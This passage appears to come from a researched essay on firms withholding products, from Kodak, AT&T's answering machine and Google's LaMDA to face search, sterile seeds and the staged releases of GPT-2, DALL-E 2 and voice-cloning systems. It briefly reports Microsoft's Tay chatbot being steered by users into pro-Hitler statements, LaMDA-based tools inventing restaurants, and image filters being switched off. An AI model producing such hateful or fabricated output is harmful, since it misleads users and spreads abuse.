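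Kodak led the market but still filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Shih (2016) argues in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* that managers saw the change coming but had no good way to profit from it. Film was so hard to make that only two competitors could seriously challenge Kodak, whereas any good engineer could assemble a digital camera from purchased parts. Smartphones then took most of the digital camera market. Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, so he has a record to defend, but Vinokurova and Kapoor also conclude that competition kept digital cameras from being very profitable for anyone. An earlier launch would probably have given Kodak a few good years without replacing its film earnings.

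### Bell Labs and the answering machine

AT&T, which had a monopoly on the American telephone system, has a worse record. In early 1934, Clarence Hickman, an engineer at its research arm, Bell Labs, had a machine in his office that answered the telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. Wu's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* draws on research by the historian Mark Clark, who found the company's internal memoranda and published *Suppressing Innovation* in 1993.

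AT&T's managers feared that the possibility of being recorded would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". They thought business people might worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract, and that nobody would want to discuss anything improper. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* reports that a company that had tried to sell an earlier magnetic recorder claimed AT&T stood to lose up to a third of its business, but that company had a product to promote. AT&T's fear was a variation on the replacement effect, because it expected the answering machine to reduce telephone use rather than replace the telephone.

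Wu exaggerates when he writes that AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research into magnetic storage and concealed Hickman's work for more than sixty years. Hickman's paper *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* described the recording method in detail in the company's own technical journal. According to Begun's *Magnetic Recording Equipment* (1949), Bell Labs built a magnetic recorder in 1936 that let people hear how they sounded on the telephone, and later showed it at the New York World's Fair. By 1940 AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, was making a recorder for voice training and weather announcements.

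AT&T held back magnetic recording for consumers, the use that worried it. Clark's wording, as Wu quotes it, is narrower than Wu's summary. Clark wrote that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged others from doing so.

The company could do this for a long time because it controlled the network. AT&T and its federal regulator forbade customers to use other companies' answering machines for a number of years (Recording History, *AT&T's Response*). Phonograph-based machines had existed since the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to the private telephone systems of large firms (Clark and Nielsen 1995, *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections*). By 1949, European companies had been making telephone recorders for many years.

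Historians disagree about when the delay ended. Clark and Nielsen date the first magnetic answering machines on the American market to 1953. Recording History's *Expanding Use of the Answering Machine in the 1950s* describes one that went on sale in 1949, and Morton writes in *Answering Machines* that local Bell companies began leasing machines to customers in 1950. Americans therefore waited between 15 and 19 years after Hickman's prototype.

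AT&T's fear was mistaken. Some of its local companies ignored instructions to discourage answering machines and found that renting them out was good business. By the early 1980s, annual sales of the machines had passed one million. AT&T's rules blocked competitors who might have exposed the mistake much sooner.

### Google's chatbot

Google had no such control over its rivals. Its chatbot began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer. He and other researchers named it Meena and trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Google first described it publicly in a 2020 research paper.

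The team behind Google's chatbot Meena wanted to release it, if only in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, the project's product manager until 2020, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google had announced those principles in 2018, around the time employees were protesting its work on a military AI project.

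Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the Transformer, the type of model that ChatGPT and most other chatbots use. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to give outside researchers access, to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. Fox Business reports that executives repeatedly turned them down, although the Assistant team experimented with the model.

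In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations with the chatbot LaMDA at the company's annual conference, but Google did not let the public use it. Pichai later asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay at Google but would not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which launched its own chatbots the next year.

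Google may have come close to releasing LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared. This rests on the account of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, who said the company considered launching a version at its May 2022 conference. Lemoine had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, and said Google dropped the plan when this caused controversy inside the company. Google rejected the conclusion and fired Lemoine that year for publishing conversations with the chatbot, so Lemoine is not a neutral witness.

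In December 2022, after ChatGPT's launch, Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, told staff that "reputational risk" called for caution. They argued that people expected to be able to trust Google's answers, so mistakes would hurt Google more than they would hurt a small start-up.

Pichai announced Bard on February 6, 2023, when Microsoft was about to present a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, given how much excitement there was about chatbots.

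### Reputation or safety

Google's people have given two explanations for the long wait, and there is evidence for both.

| | Fear for Google's reputation | Concern about safety and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons leaders gave before Bard | Pichai and Dean cited "reputational risk" to staff in December 2022 | Executives told the team that the chatbot fell short of Google's standards on safety and fairness |
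| Later accounts | Nemade blamed worries about public relations | Pichai said in 2026 that quality and toxicity had held the chatbot back |
| Behaviour of the technology | A widely shared mistake could have hurt trust in Google's search engine | Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist |
| Events after ChatGPT | Google gave an imperfect Bard to testers within ten weeks | Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over several years |

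Nemade, the product manager, told one reporter that leaders had rejected Meena on safety and fairness grounds. In Kantrowitz, *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade instead emphasized public relations and the memory of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to produce statements supporting Hitler. The two accounts are compatible, since an offensive chatbot can hurt its users and embarrass the company that made it.

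Nemade also believes that Google would not have released the technology without pressure from OpenAI. But Nemade stopped working on the chatbot in 2020 and would not have seen the later decisions from the inside. If Lemoine is right about May 2022, Google was considering a launch before ChatGPT came out. There is also reason to doubt Pichai's 2026 explanation. He was responsible for the delay, he gave the explanation years later, and it is more flattering than the one staff heard in 2022.

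The timing fits the reputational explanation better. LaMDA cannot have become much safer in the ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, but the risk to Google's reputation changed a great deal. The public had shown it would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, and Google now looked slow. Still, a company that cared only about users might also have changed its mind, because people could already get made-up answers from ChatGPT. A later section, "How to tell caution from timidity", discusses which motive was stronger.

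Microsoft's conduct suggests that a company's size and the memory of a past failure were not enough to stop a launch. Microsoft was also huge, and Tay had been its own failure, but it still put a chatbot into Bing. When users reported disturbing conversations, it limited the length of chats and kept the chatbot running. One important difference was that Bing had a small share of the search market, so Microsoft had much less to lose there than Alphabet, which got most of its revenue from search advertising. Alphabet's executives feared for that business, perhaps because they expected people to lose trust in search, or perhaps because they expected people to ask a chatbot instead of clicking on advertisements. The second reason would be the replacement effect, but the reporting does not separate the two.

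### What waiting cost Google

Kantrowitz considers Google's unreleased chatbot equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better, but Google lost its lead with the public to OpenAI, a much smaller company. OpenAI got the users, the publicity and a search partnership with Microsoft. Google also lost De Freitas and Shazeer for almost three years, until they returned in August 2024, when Google licensed their start-up's technology.

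Nobody knows how much of this an earlier launch would have prevented. A version of Meena released in 2020 might have found few users, or it might have repeated Tay's failure and made Google even more cautious. Google's spokesman argued that a research prototype is far from a product that people can safely use every day. OpenAI's success in late 2022 is limited evidence of what Google could have achieved two years earlier with a weaker model.

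Google's recovery took about three years. It renamed Bard to Gemini, and Gemini's progress prompted OpenAI's "Code Red" in December 2025. On October 28, 2026, Alphabet said that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once, and Google can promote Gemini to everyone who uses its search engine or phone software. Even so, with that many users, Google has not suffered a permanent loss from launching second.

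Pichai had predicted something like this in February 2023, when he told employees that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market. The search business that made Google hesitate also helped pay for catching up, because advertisers kept spending while the company improved its models. Kodak's film income, by contrast, shrank as digital cameras spread. Most AI developers are closer to Kodak in this respect. A company that depends on selling access to its models has no other business to support it while it waits, so Google's recovery is little evidence of whether such a company could afford to come second, even by two or three months.

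## Firms that held back products to protect others

Years before Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public, it held back a tool that could identify strangers by their faces. Facebook held back a similar tool. Both companies seem to have worried that users would harm other people with these tools, which makes face search a closer parallel to an AI developer's safety delay than LaMDA is. Smaller companies released face search anyway. By contrast, Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, and no company has sold them in the 27 years since.

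### Face search at Google and Facebook

A face search engine converts a photograph into a faceprint, a set of numbers describing the face, and compares it with faceprints made from pictures on the web. It then shows the matching pictures with links to their source pages, which often reveal the person's name, job and friends. A protester outside an abortion clinic could use such an engine to identify a patient from a snapshot.

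In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference that Google had built face recognition technology and withheld it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology the company had built and then decided to stop. Facebook later made an app for its staff that named the person in front of a phone's camera. The company said in 2019 that the app recognized only employees and those of their friends who had turned face recognition on, so by that account it could not identify strangers in general.

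Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book about the facial-recognition industry, told a podcast by the digital rights group EFF that both companies had developed face search internally and decided it "was too much". In Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties*, she says technology companies had all agreed that nobody should build an app for identifying strangers. Such an agreement would be an industry norm against release, although each company could have reached that decision separately.

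The companies also had a financial reason to withhold face search. A 2008 Illinois law forbids private companies to collect people's faceprints without written consent, with penalties of up to $5,000. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under this law over a feature that helped users tag friends in photos. At $5,000 per person, a face search engine covering all of Illinois's roughly 12.5 million residents could have cost its owner more than $60 billion. But the lawsuit against Facebook began in 2015, four years after Schmidt's remarks, so fear of the law better explains why the companies continued to withhold face search than why Google first did.

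### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Clearview AI launched its face search app in 2017. Its technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, had made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people in photos. The journalist Kashmir Hill says the company made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one".

Larger companies had made Clearview's work easier. Facebook's users had uploaded and tagged so many pictures of the same people that researchers could use the pictures to train much better face recognition. Facebook also made everyone's profile photo public. The payment service Venmo displayed real transactions on its home page with users' photos, and Ton-That's software collected millions of faces by visiting the page every few seconds. A firm that withholds a product but leaves the data needed to build it public makes it easier for a rival to build the same product.

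Clearview was willing to sell to almost anyone. *Your Face Belongs to Us*, an interview with Hill (Hendrix, 2023), describes how the company first approached hotels, property firms and billionaires. A security executive at one property firm, who had worked for the New York police, introduced Clearview to former colleagues there. Officers could then start a free trial with little more than an email address. They used the app in real cases before any independent body had tested its accuracy.

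The public got face search from other companies. FindFace, a Russian app launched in 2016, matched photos against profiles on the country's largest social network. PimEyes, which started in Poland in 2017, searches the open web. When Hill demonstrated PimEyes at Harvard, it had 2.8 billion faces in its database and cost about $30 a month.

The substitution time was therefore five or six years, counting from Schmidt's remarks. That probably overstates how much protection Google's restraint provided, because face recognition improved a great deal in those years and a public version from 2011 would have made many more mistakes than a later one. Lawmakers also made little use of the time. Illinois already had its law, and Congress passed nothing comparable.

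### What happened to the companies that broke the norm

Clearview's launch went unnoticed for more than two years. Hill learned of the company in 2019, when someone passed on a document that the Atlanta police had released under a public records request. She published the story in January 2020. A release to selected customers can therefore be much harder to spot than a public launch.

Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and Venmo then told Clearview to stop collecting photos from their sites. As far as Hill knows, Clearview didn't change its practices and none of the companies sued. Clearview's database grew from 3 billion faces in 2020 to 30 billion by 2023.

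Governments did more to restrain Clearview. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that it had broken the law by adding people to its database without their consent. By September 2023 the company had not paid any of the resulting fines, but it had stopped doing business in Europe. In the United States, it settled an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawsuit by agreeing not to sell the database to private companies or individuals. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the plaintiffs a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million, because the company could not afford a large cash payment.

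The last settlement helps explain why small companies broke the norm and large ones did not. A possible bill of $60 billion strongly deters Google, which has that much to lose, but matters little to a start-up that would go bankrupt long before paying it. Liability can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as described earlier, but only among firms rich enough to pay.

California relies on individuals to ask Clearview to delete their data, but fewer than a thousand of the state's nearly 40 million residents did so over two years. Regulators have paid less attention to PimEyes, which has its headquarters in the United Arab Emirates and a director in the country of Georgia. PimEyes blocked searches for children's faces after Hill wrote about the danger, but kept selling searches for adults' faces. As a result, Clearview ended up selling mainly to the police, while the lesser-known PimEyes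 served the public.

In one sense the norm survived, because Google and Facebook still did not launch face search after Clearview did. They gave up little revenue, since they earned their money from advertising and did not need to sell searches to the police. But their restraint no longer kept face search from anyone with $30. It also withheld the technology from people who would have benefited from it. Police have used Clearview to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, and some people use face search to check that a dating-site match is genuine.

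### Whether the large firms still hold back

Most recent evidence is about Facebook's owner, Meta. It shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) reports that Meta also considered face recognition in 2021 for the first version of its camera-equipped Ray-Ban glasses, but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical questions.

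Meta later revived the plan. In February 2026 the New York Times reported on a feature called Name Tag, which would identify people the wearer looked at and provide information about them through Meta's AI assistant. According to MacRumors (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the feature to set the company's glasses apart from others. An internal memo proposed launching it "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses* reports that the memo also acknowledged "safety and privacy risks".

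The memo is fairly good evidence that Meta was by then holding back because it expected a backlash. A company concerned mainly about the people its customers might identify would have little reason to wait until its critics were distracted.

Democratic senators asked Meta how it would obtain consent and prevent misuse, and ACLU of Massachusetts announced that 75 organizations had asked the company to halt and disavow its facial recognition plan. Their joint letter, ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026), warned that stalkers and federal agents could silently identify people in public.

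In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found code for facial recognition in the phone app for Meta's smart glasses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the code had been there since January, on 50 million phones, although Meta had said publicly that it had made no final decision on the feature. Users couldn't turn the feature on. Meta removed the code a day after WIRED found it and denied that the two were related.

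Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes Meta's earlier defense of itself: "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not." This was true, but a company can easily use the same fact to justify a launch.

Meta had still not announced face recognition by its product event in September 2026. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) lists new camera glasses and a model without a camera, but not that feature. The large firms' restraint has therefore lasted about 15 years, though Meta came close to ending it.

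Withholding built-in facial recognition from smart glasses probably still protects people to some extent. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with the face search engine PimEyes and identified strangers on the Boston subway, so a determined wearer can already do this. A built-in feature would give the same ability to millions of people who would never assemble such a system themselves.

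### Monsanto's sterile seeds

In March 1998 Delta and Pine Land, the largest American cotton seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to make crops produce infertile seeds. Before selling its seed, the company would treat it with a chemical that would activate a chain of added genes. The farmer's crop would grow normally, but a toxin would kill the embryos in the seeds it produced. Farmers would have to buy new seed every year instead of saving some of the harvest. Critics called the method Terminator technology.

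Monsanto agreed to buy Delta and Pine Land two months later, and opposition grew quickly. Farmers in southern India burned Monsanto's cotton trials in late 1998, partly because of a false rumour that the plants contained Terminator genes. The CGIAR, a network of public crop research centres, said it would keep the technology out of its seeds. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds agricultural research in poor countries, urged Monsanto's board to reject the technology. That October, Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised in an open letter to Conway that the company would not commercialize sterile seeds.

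Monsanto gave up only a possible product, whereas Google had held back one that existed. Shapiro's letter said that the company did not yet own any such technology, that Delta and Pine Land's version was at least five years from the market, and that it might never work commercially. Monsanto could also protect its profits in other ways. American farmers who bought its genetically modified soybeans signed contracts not to save the seed, and the US Supreme Court unanimously sided with Monsanto against an Indiana farmer in 2013.

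In May 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, recommended that governments not approve field trials of such seeds without adequate scientific data to justify them. They reaffirmed this in 2006. The recommendation, often called a moratorium, is not legally binding, and the United States has never joined the treaty. Some national laws were stricter. India denied plant variety protection to seeds containing the technology in 2001, and Brazil banned their sale in 2005.

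Monsanto has kept its promise not to sell sterile seeds. It abandoned its purchase of Delta and Pine Land in December 1999 but bought the company in 2007, gaining its share of the patent. By then Monsanto was describing the promise as one about food crops, which left some room for cotton. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, has not sold sterile seeds either.

### Why the seed pledge lasted

One explanation is that patents, buyers and governments kept any rival from profiting from sterile seeds. Patents are the weakest part of this explanation. Delta and Pine Land never made Monsanto's promise, and one of its executives said in 2000 that the company was still moving ahead. It had the patent and more than seven years to use it before Monsanto took it over, yet it sold no sterile seeds. Other companies held patents on other methods, and no one has started selling sterile seeds since the 1998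 patent expired.

Buyers' interests better explain why competition undermined Google's restraint on face search but reinforced Monsanto's on sterile seeds. Someone who pays for face search wants to identify people, and the harm falls on somebody else. A farmer gains nothing from sterility, which exists to make the farmer pay again. A company selling sterile seeds would therefore have had to offer a better crop or a lower price, while its rivals could advertise seeds that farmers could replant.

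India and Brazil banned the technology. It would have been most valuable to seed companies in countries like these, where many farmers save seed and contracts are hard to enforce. In the United States, where it remained legal, companies could already rely on contracts and patent suits.

The technology may also have been too difficult, since making several added genes all work reliably in a crop is much harder in a field than in a greenhouse. It is therefore impossible to tell how much buyers and governments prolonged the restraint. But Delta and Pine Land did not launch the seeds either, which is strong evidence that Monsanto's promise was not the main reason they stayed off the market.

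### Wider surveys of restraint

Two case studies can't show how common lasting restraint is. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, and describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust.

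Maas thinks people underestimate how often developers hold back technology. Weapons that were built are easy to remember, but an abandoned proposal may survive only in an archive. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when its developers stopped because of the risks or public pressure.

Some technologies on the list may simply have been unprofitable or inferior. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But the batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range, which would have put off most buyers anyway. Cost also helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas admits that the reasons are often hard to separate. Many of the examples are also government weapons projects, which are weak evidence about a company with a finished product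 and impatient customers.

The research group AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more detail. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but did not pursue, or pursued slowly, because of harm to others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes three of them.

Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, a form of geoengineering, might provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most experiments. Nuclear power spread widely from the 1950s, but some countries have banned it, and American safety rules have raised construction costs about tenfold. Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by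 more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Review boards prevented any such trial on ethical grounds until several vaccines had been approved by the ordinary route.

AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own examples is that the incentives are unclear. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer would not necessarily have earned much more, since demand was not changing quickly. A company shows little restraint by giving up a benefit it could not have collected.

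This objection is strongest for challenge trials and weaker for geoengineering. By AI Impacts' estimates, a country that received 1% of the lowest benefit would gain $10 billion a year, enough to cover the highest cost. Several large countries could expect more than that, although the estimates leave out the risk of side effects and anger from neighbouring countries.

Nuclear power shows a different problem with the objection, because plants became unprofitable in many places partly as a result of the restrictions. Building fewer plants also gave the industry fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so costs stayed high. When rules or public opposition restrain a technology by making it unprofitable, the lack of profit does not count against it as a case of restraint.

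### What separates lasting from short-lived restraint

The cases differ in who wanted the product and whether anyone could stop a newcomer from supplying it.

| Technology | Who wanted it | Who could stop a newcomer | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Police, businesses and private users | Almost nobody before launch | Five or six years |
| Sterile seeds | Seed companies, but not farmers | Seed regulators and buyers | 27 years so far |
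| Nuclear power, in some countries | Utilities and some governments | Safety regulators and voters | Decades |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Some researchers and volunteers | Ethics boards and drug regulators | Rare since the 1970s |
| Geoengineering | Some researchers | Scientists, activists and governments | Decades, though research grew after 2006 |

Restraint lasted longest where somebody could stop every supplier, including those that didn't want to hold back. A nuclear plant takes years to build and is hard to hide, and a vaccine maker must submit its trial results to a regulator. But a face search start-up needed just a few engineers, some servers and photos that were already online. Once such a product exists, a fine may come too late or be more than the company can pay.

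Whoever has the authority to block a product also needs an incentive to keep blocking it. AI Impacts points out that regulators are blamed when a product they approve goes wrong but get little credit when one goes well. This makes them cautious even when caution leads to many deaths, as it may have done with vaccines. A company has nearly the opposite incentive, because it profits from a successful launch while others often bear the harm.

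Scientists can sometimes enforce restraint themselves while a field is small, as they did with the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA. Influential scientists can also end that restraint quickly. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on researching it in 2006.

Whether restraint lasts depends as much on demand as on supply. Monsanto lost nothing by keeping its promise not to sell sterile seeds because farmers disliked them, but demand for face search gave other companies a reason to sell it. Maas also finds that unilateral restraint was easier when development was long and uncertain, brought in no profits along the way, and was controlled by a single institution. These conditions are mostly missing in AI, where several developers sell each generation of models and use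 the revenue to help build the next.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that training the strongest models takes very large facilities, and AI Impacts thinks the lessons of nuclear power will carry over better if that remains true. But an inspector can recognize a half-built reactor, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. Restraint may also need to be more complete for AI. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so preventing most plants prevents most of the harm. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, restraint by every developer but one would not be enough.

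## AI developers' delays from 2019 to 2024

Between 2019 and 2024, AI developers held back a text generator, an image generator, two voice-copying systems and a chatbot. Each time, another organization released something comparable within about eight months. Restraint over nuclear plants and vaccine trials lasted because somebody could stop newcomers, a power nobody had over AI models in this period.

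### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model wrote by repeatedly predicting the next word and could keep a news story coherent for about a page. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write fake news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. The company therefore released only a small version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

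OpenAI called this decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish.

In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, which it described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released the full model on November 5 (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). The table gives each version's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the credibility score out of 10 that readers gave its text.

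| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores came from Cornell University, one of four research partners that studied the larger models before their public release. In an earlier Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from The New York Times. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the model might have done worse unaided. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases,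 and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect its text.

Machine-written text turned out to be hard to detect. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought a system in everyday use would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. If 1 post in 100 were machine-written and a detector misclassified 5% of posts of either kind, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 human-written ones.

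By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. It was also more willing to release the full model because readers found its text only slightly more credible than the August version's. But the increase looked small partly because OpenAI had already released the August version. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than that version and 0.84 points higher than the May version. A developer that compares each release only with the last one could end up releasing a dangerous model without ever taking a large step.

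### The copies of GPT-2

By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. For a while, most of those who could publish a large model chose not to. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of their text generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model. Connor Leahy, a student who had trained a rough copy of the full GPT-2, decided not to release it. Leahy explained in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might save someone much of the computing needed to build a better one.

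Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in late August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement. They had no experience with language models and adapted Grover's code. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the computing cost at about $50,000. They argued that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because so many people could copy it, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text.

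In February the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton had expected any of dozens of laboratories to produce similar work within "a month or two" (Lipton, 2019, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*). He may have been right about what the laboratories could do, but a full-size copy took six months to reach the public. Some of the delay therefore came from other groups' restraint, which was close to a release norm but lasted only until somebody with the means to publish disagreed with it.

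OpenAI waited about ten more weeks after the students' release. It acknowledged that others had also released larger models since August, but said it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Those last weeks of delay can have done very little to hinder anyone who wanted to misuse a text generator.

### The charge that the delay was publicity

Many academics thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to attract attention, a complaint Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* the day after the announcement. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they all publish at the same time. According to The Next Web, the researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large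 model but no researcher Gardner knew had.

Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied for OpenAI that they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm. They also said they had never meant to suggest that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous. They were unsure whether it was, and they were concerned about text generators in general. Jack Clark, the company's policy director, gave a longer-term reason in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), saying that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work and that OpenAI was creating one.

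Both sides could be right. OpenAI clearly sought press coverage, and the delay cost it little because GPT-2 had no paying customers. But OpenAI had that coverage by the end of February, and if it had wanted only headlines, it would not have needed to spend months on studies with outside partners.

In 2025 OpenAI distanced itself from the decision, writing that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, which made practising for that moment important. Brundage, who had left the company by then, said that "none" of the caution rested on that assumption, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it at the time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The 2019 announcement supports Brundage, since it discusses spam and fake news and does not mention a sudden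 jump. But Clark's remark about examples suggests that practice was one of the aims.

Looking back on GPT-2 in 2024, Clark, who had since joined Anthropic, still thought that well-founded predictions of harm usually come true, but that researchers are bad at predicting the timing, scale and severity. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. The delay could only have given OpenAI some time to prepare, and OpenAI used that time to prepare for a danger that mostly arrived later, with better models.

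### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. In April 2022 the company introduced it to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then let in about 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. It wanted to learn how people used and misused the system before opening it to everyone. On July 20 the company began inviting a million people "over the coming weeks" (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022) and charging for heavy use.

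Among OpenAI's rivals, small companies released similar tools while large ones waited, as had happened with face search. The start-up Midjourney launched a public test version in mid-July, about three months after DALL-E 2's introduction. Stability AI officially released the weights of Stable Diffusion on August 22, after the leak described earlier. Google and Meta had similar systems but said the systems weren't ready for the public, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Will Remove Its Waitlist for DALL-E, Giving Anyone Immediate Access* (2022).

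OpenAI ended its DALL-E waiting list on September 28, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. Stable Diffusion may have forced the decision. A company with a waiting list risks losing more users once the people on it can go elsewhere, and some already had. Romero (2022), in *What You May Have Missed #3*, told readers that most of them either had access to DALL-E already or were using Stable Diffusion or Midjourney. Demand for DALL-E was still strong. It had more than 1.5 million active users when the list ended and more than 3 million five weeks later, when developers got access too (OpenAI, 2022, *DALL·E API now available in public beta*).

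But OpenAI had announced its largest expansion a month before Stable Diffusion came out. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI said it could remove the waitlist because it had better filters against sexual and violent images and new ways of detecting misuse. The post did not mention competitors, but that proves little, because few companies would admit that a rival had made them relax a safety measure. VentureBeat described the growing number of rival image generators as context for the decision but did not say that they caused it.

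The public evidence therefore shows only that Stable Diffusion was released before OpenAI opened DALL-E 2. OpenAI would most likely have opened it anyway, and competition probably brought the date forward, perhaps by weeks. Midjourney may have mattered as much as Stable Diffusion, since it opened only days before OpenAI's July announcement.

The delay made DALL-E 2 safer, because OpenAI improved its filters while relatively few people could use the system. It did much less to protect the public. From August, anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter and make images that OpenAI prohibited.

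### Voice Engine and VALL-E

Withholding gained even less time in voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's speech. In a January 2023 paper, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which needed only a three-second recording of the speaker. They warned that people might use it to impersonate others or to fool systems that identify callers by voice, and Microsoft did not release the model.

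Later the same month, the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning tool to the public. It needed a longer recording than VALL-E did, but long recordings of celebrities are easy to find. Within days, users of the online forum 4chan had posted fake clips of famous people making hateful statements. In response, ElevenLabs limited cloning to paying customers.

OpenAI had developed its own system, Voice Engine, in late 2022. It used Voice Engine for the preset voices in its products, but did not disclose that the system could copy a voice from a 15-second sample until March 29, 2024. Even then it gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI said the risks were especially serious in an election year, and it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

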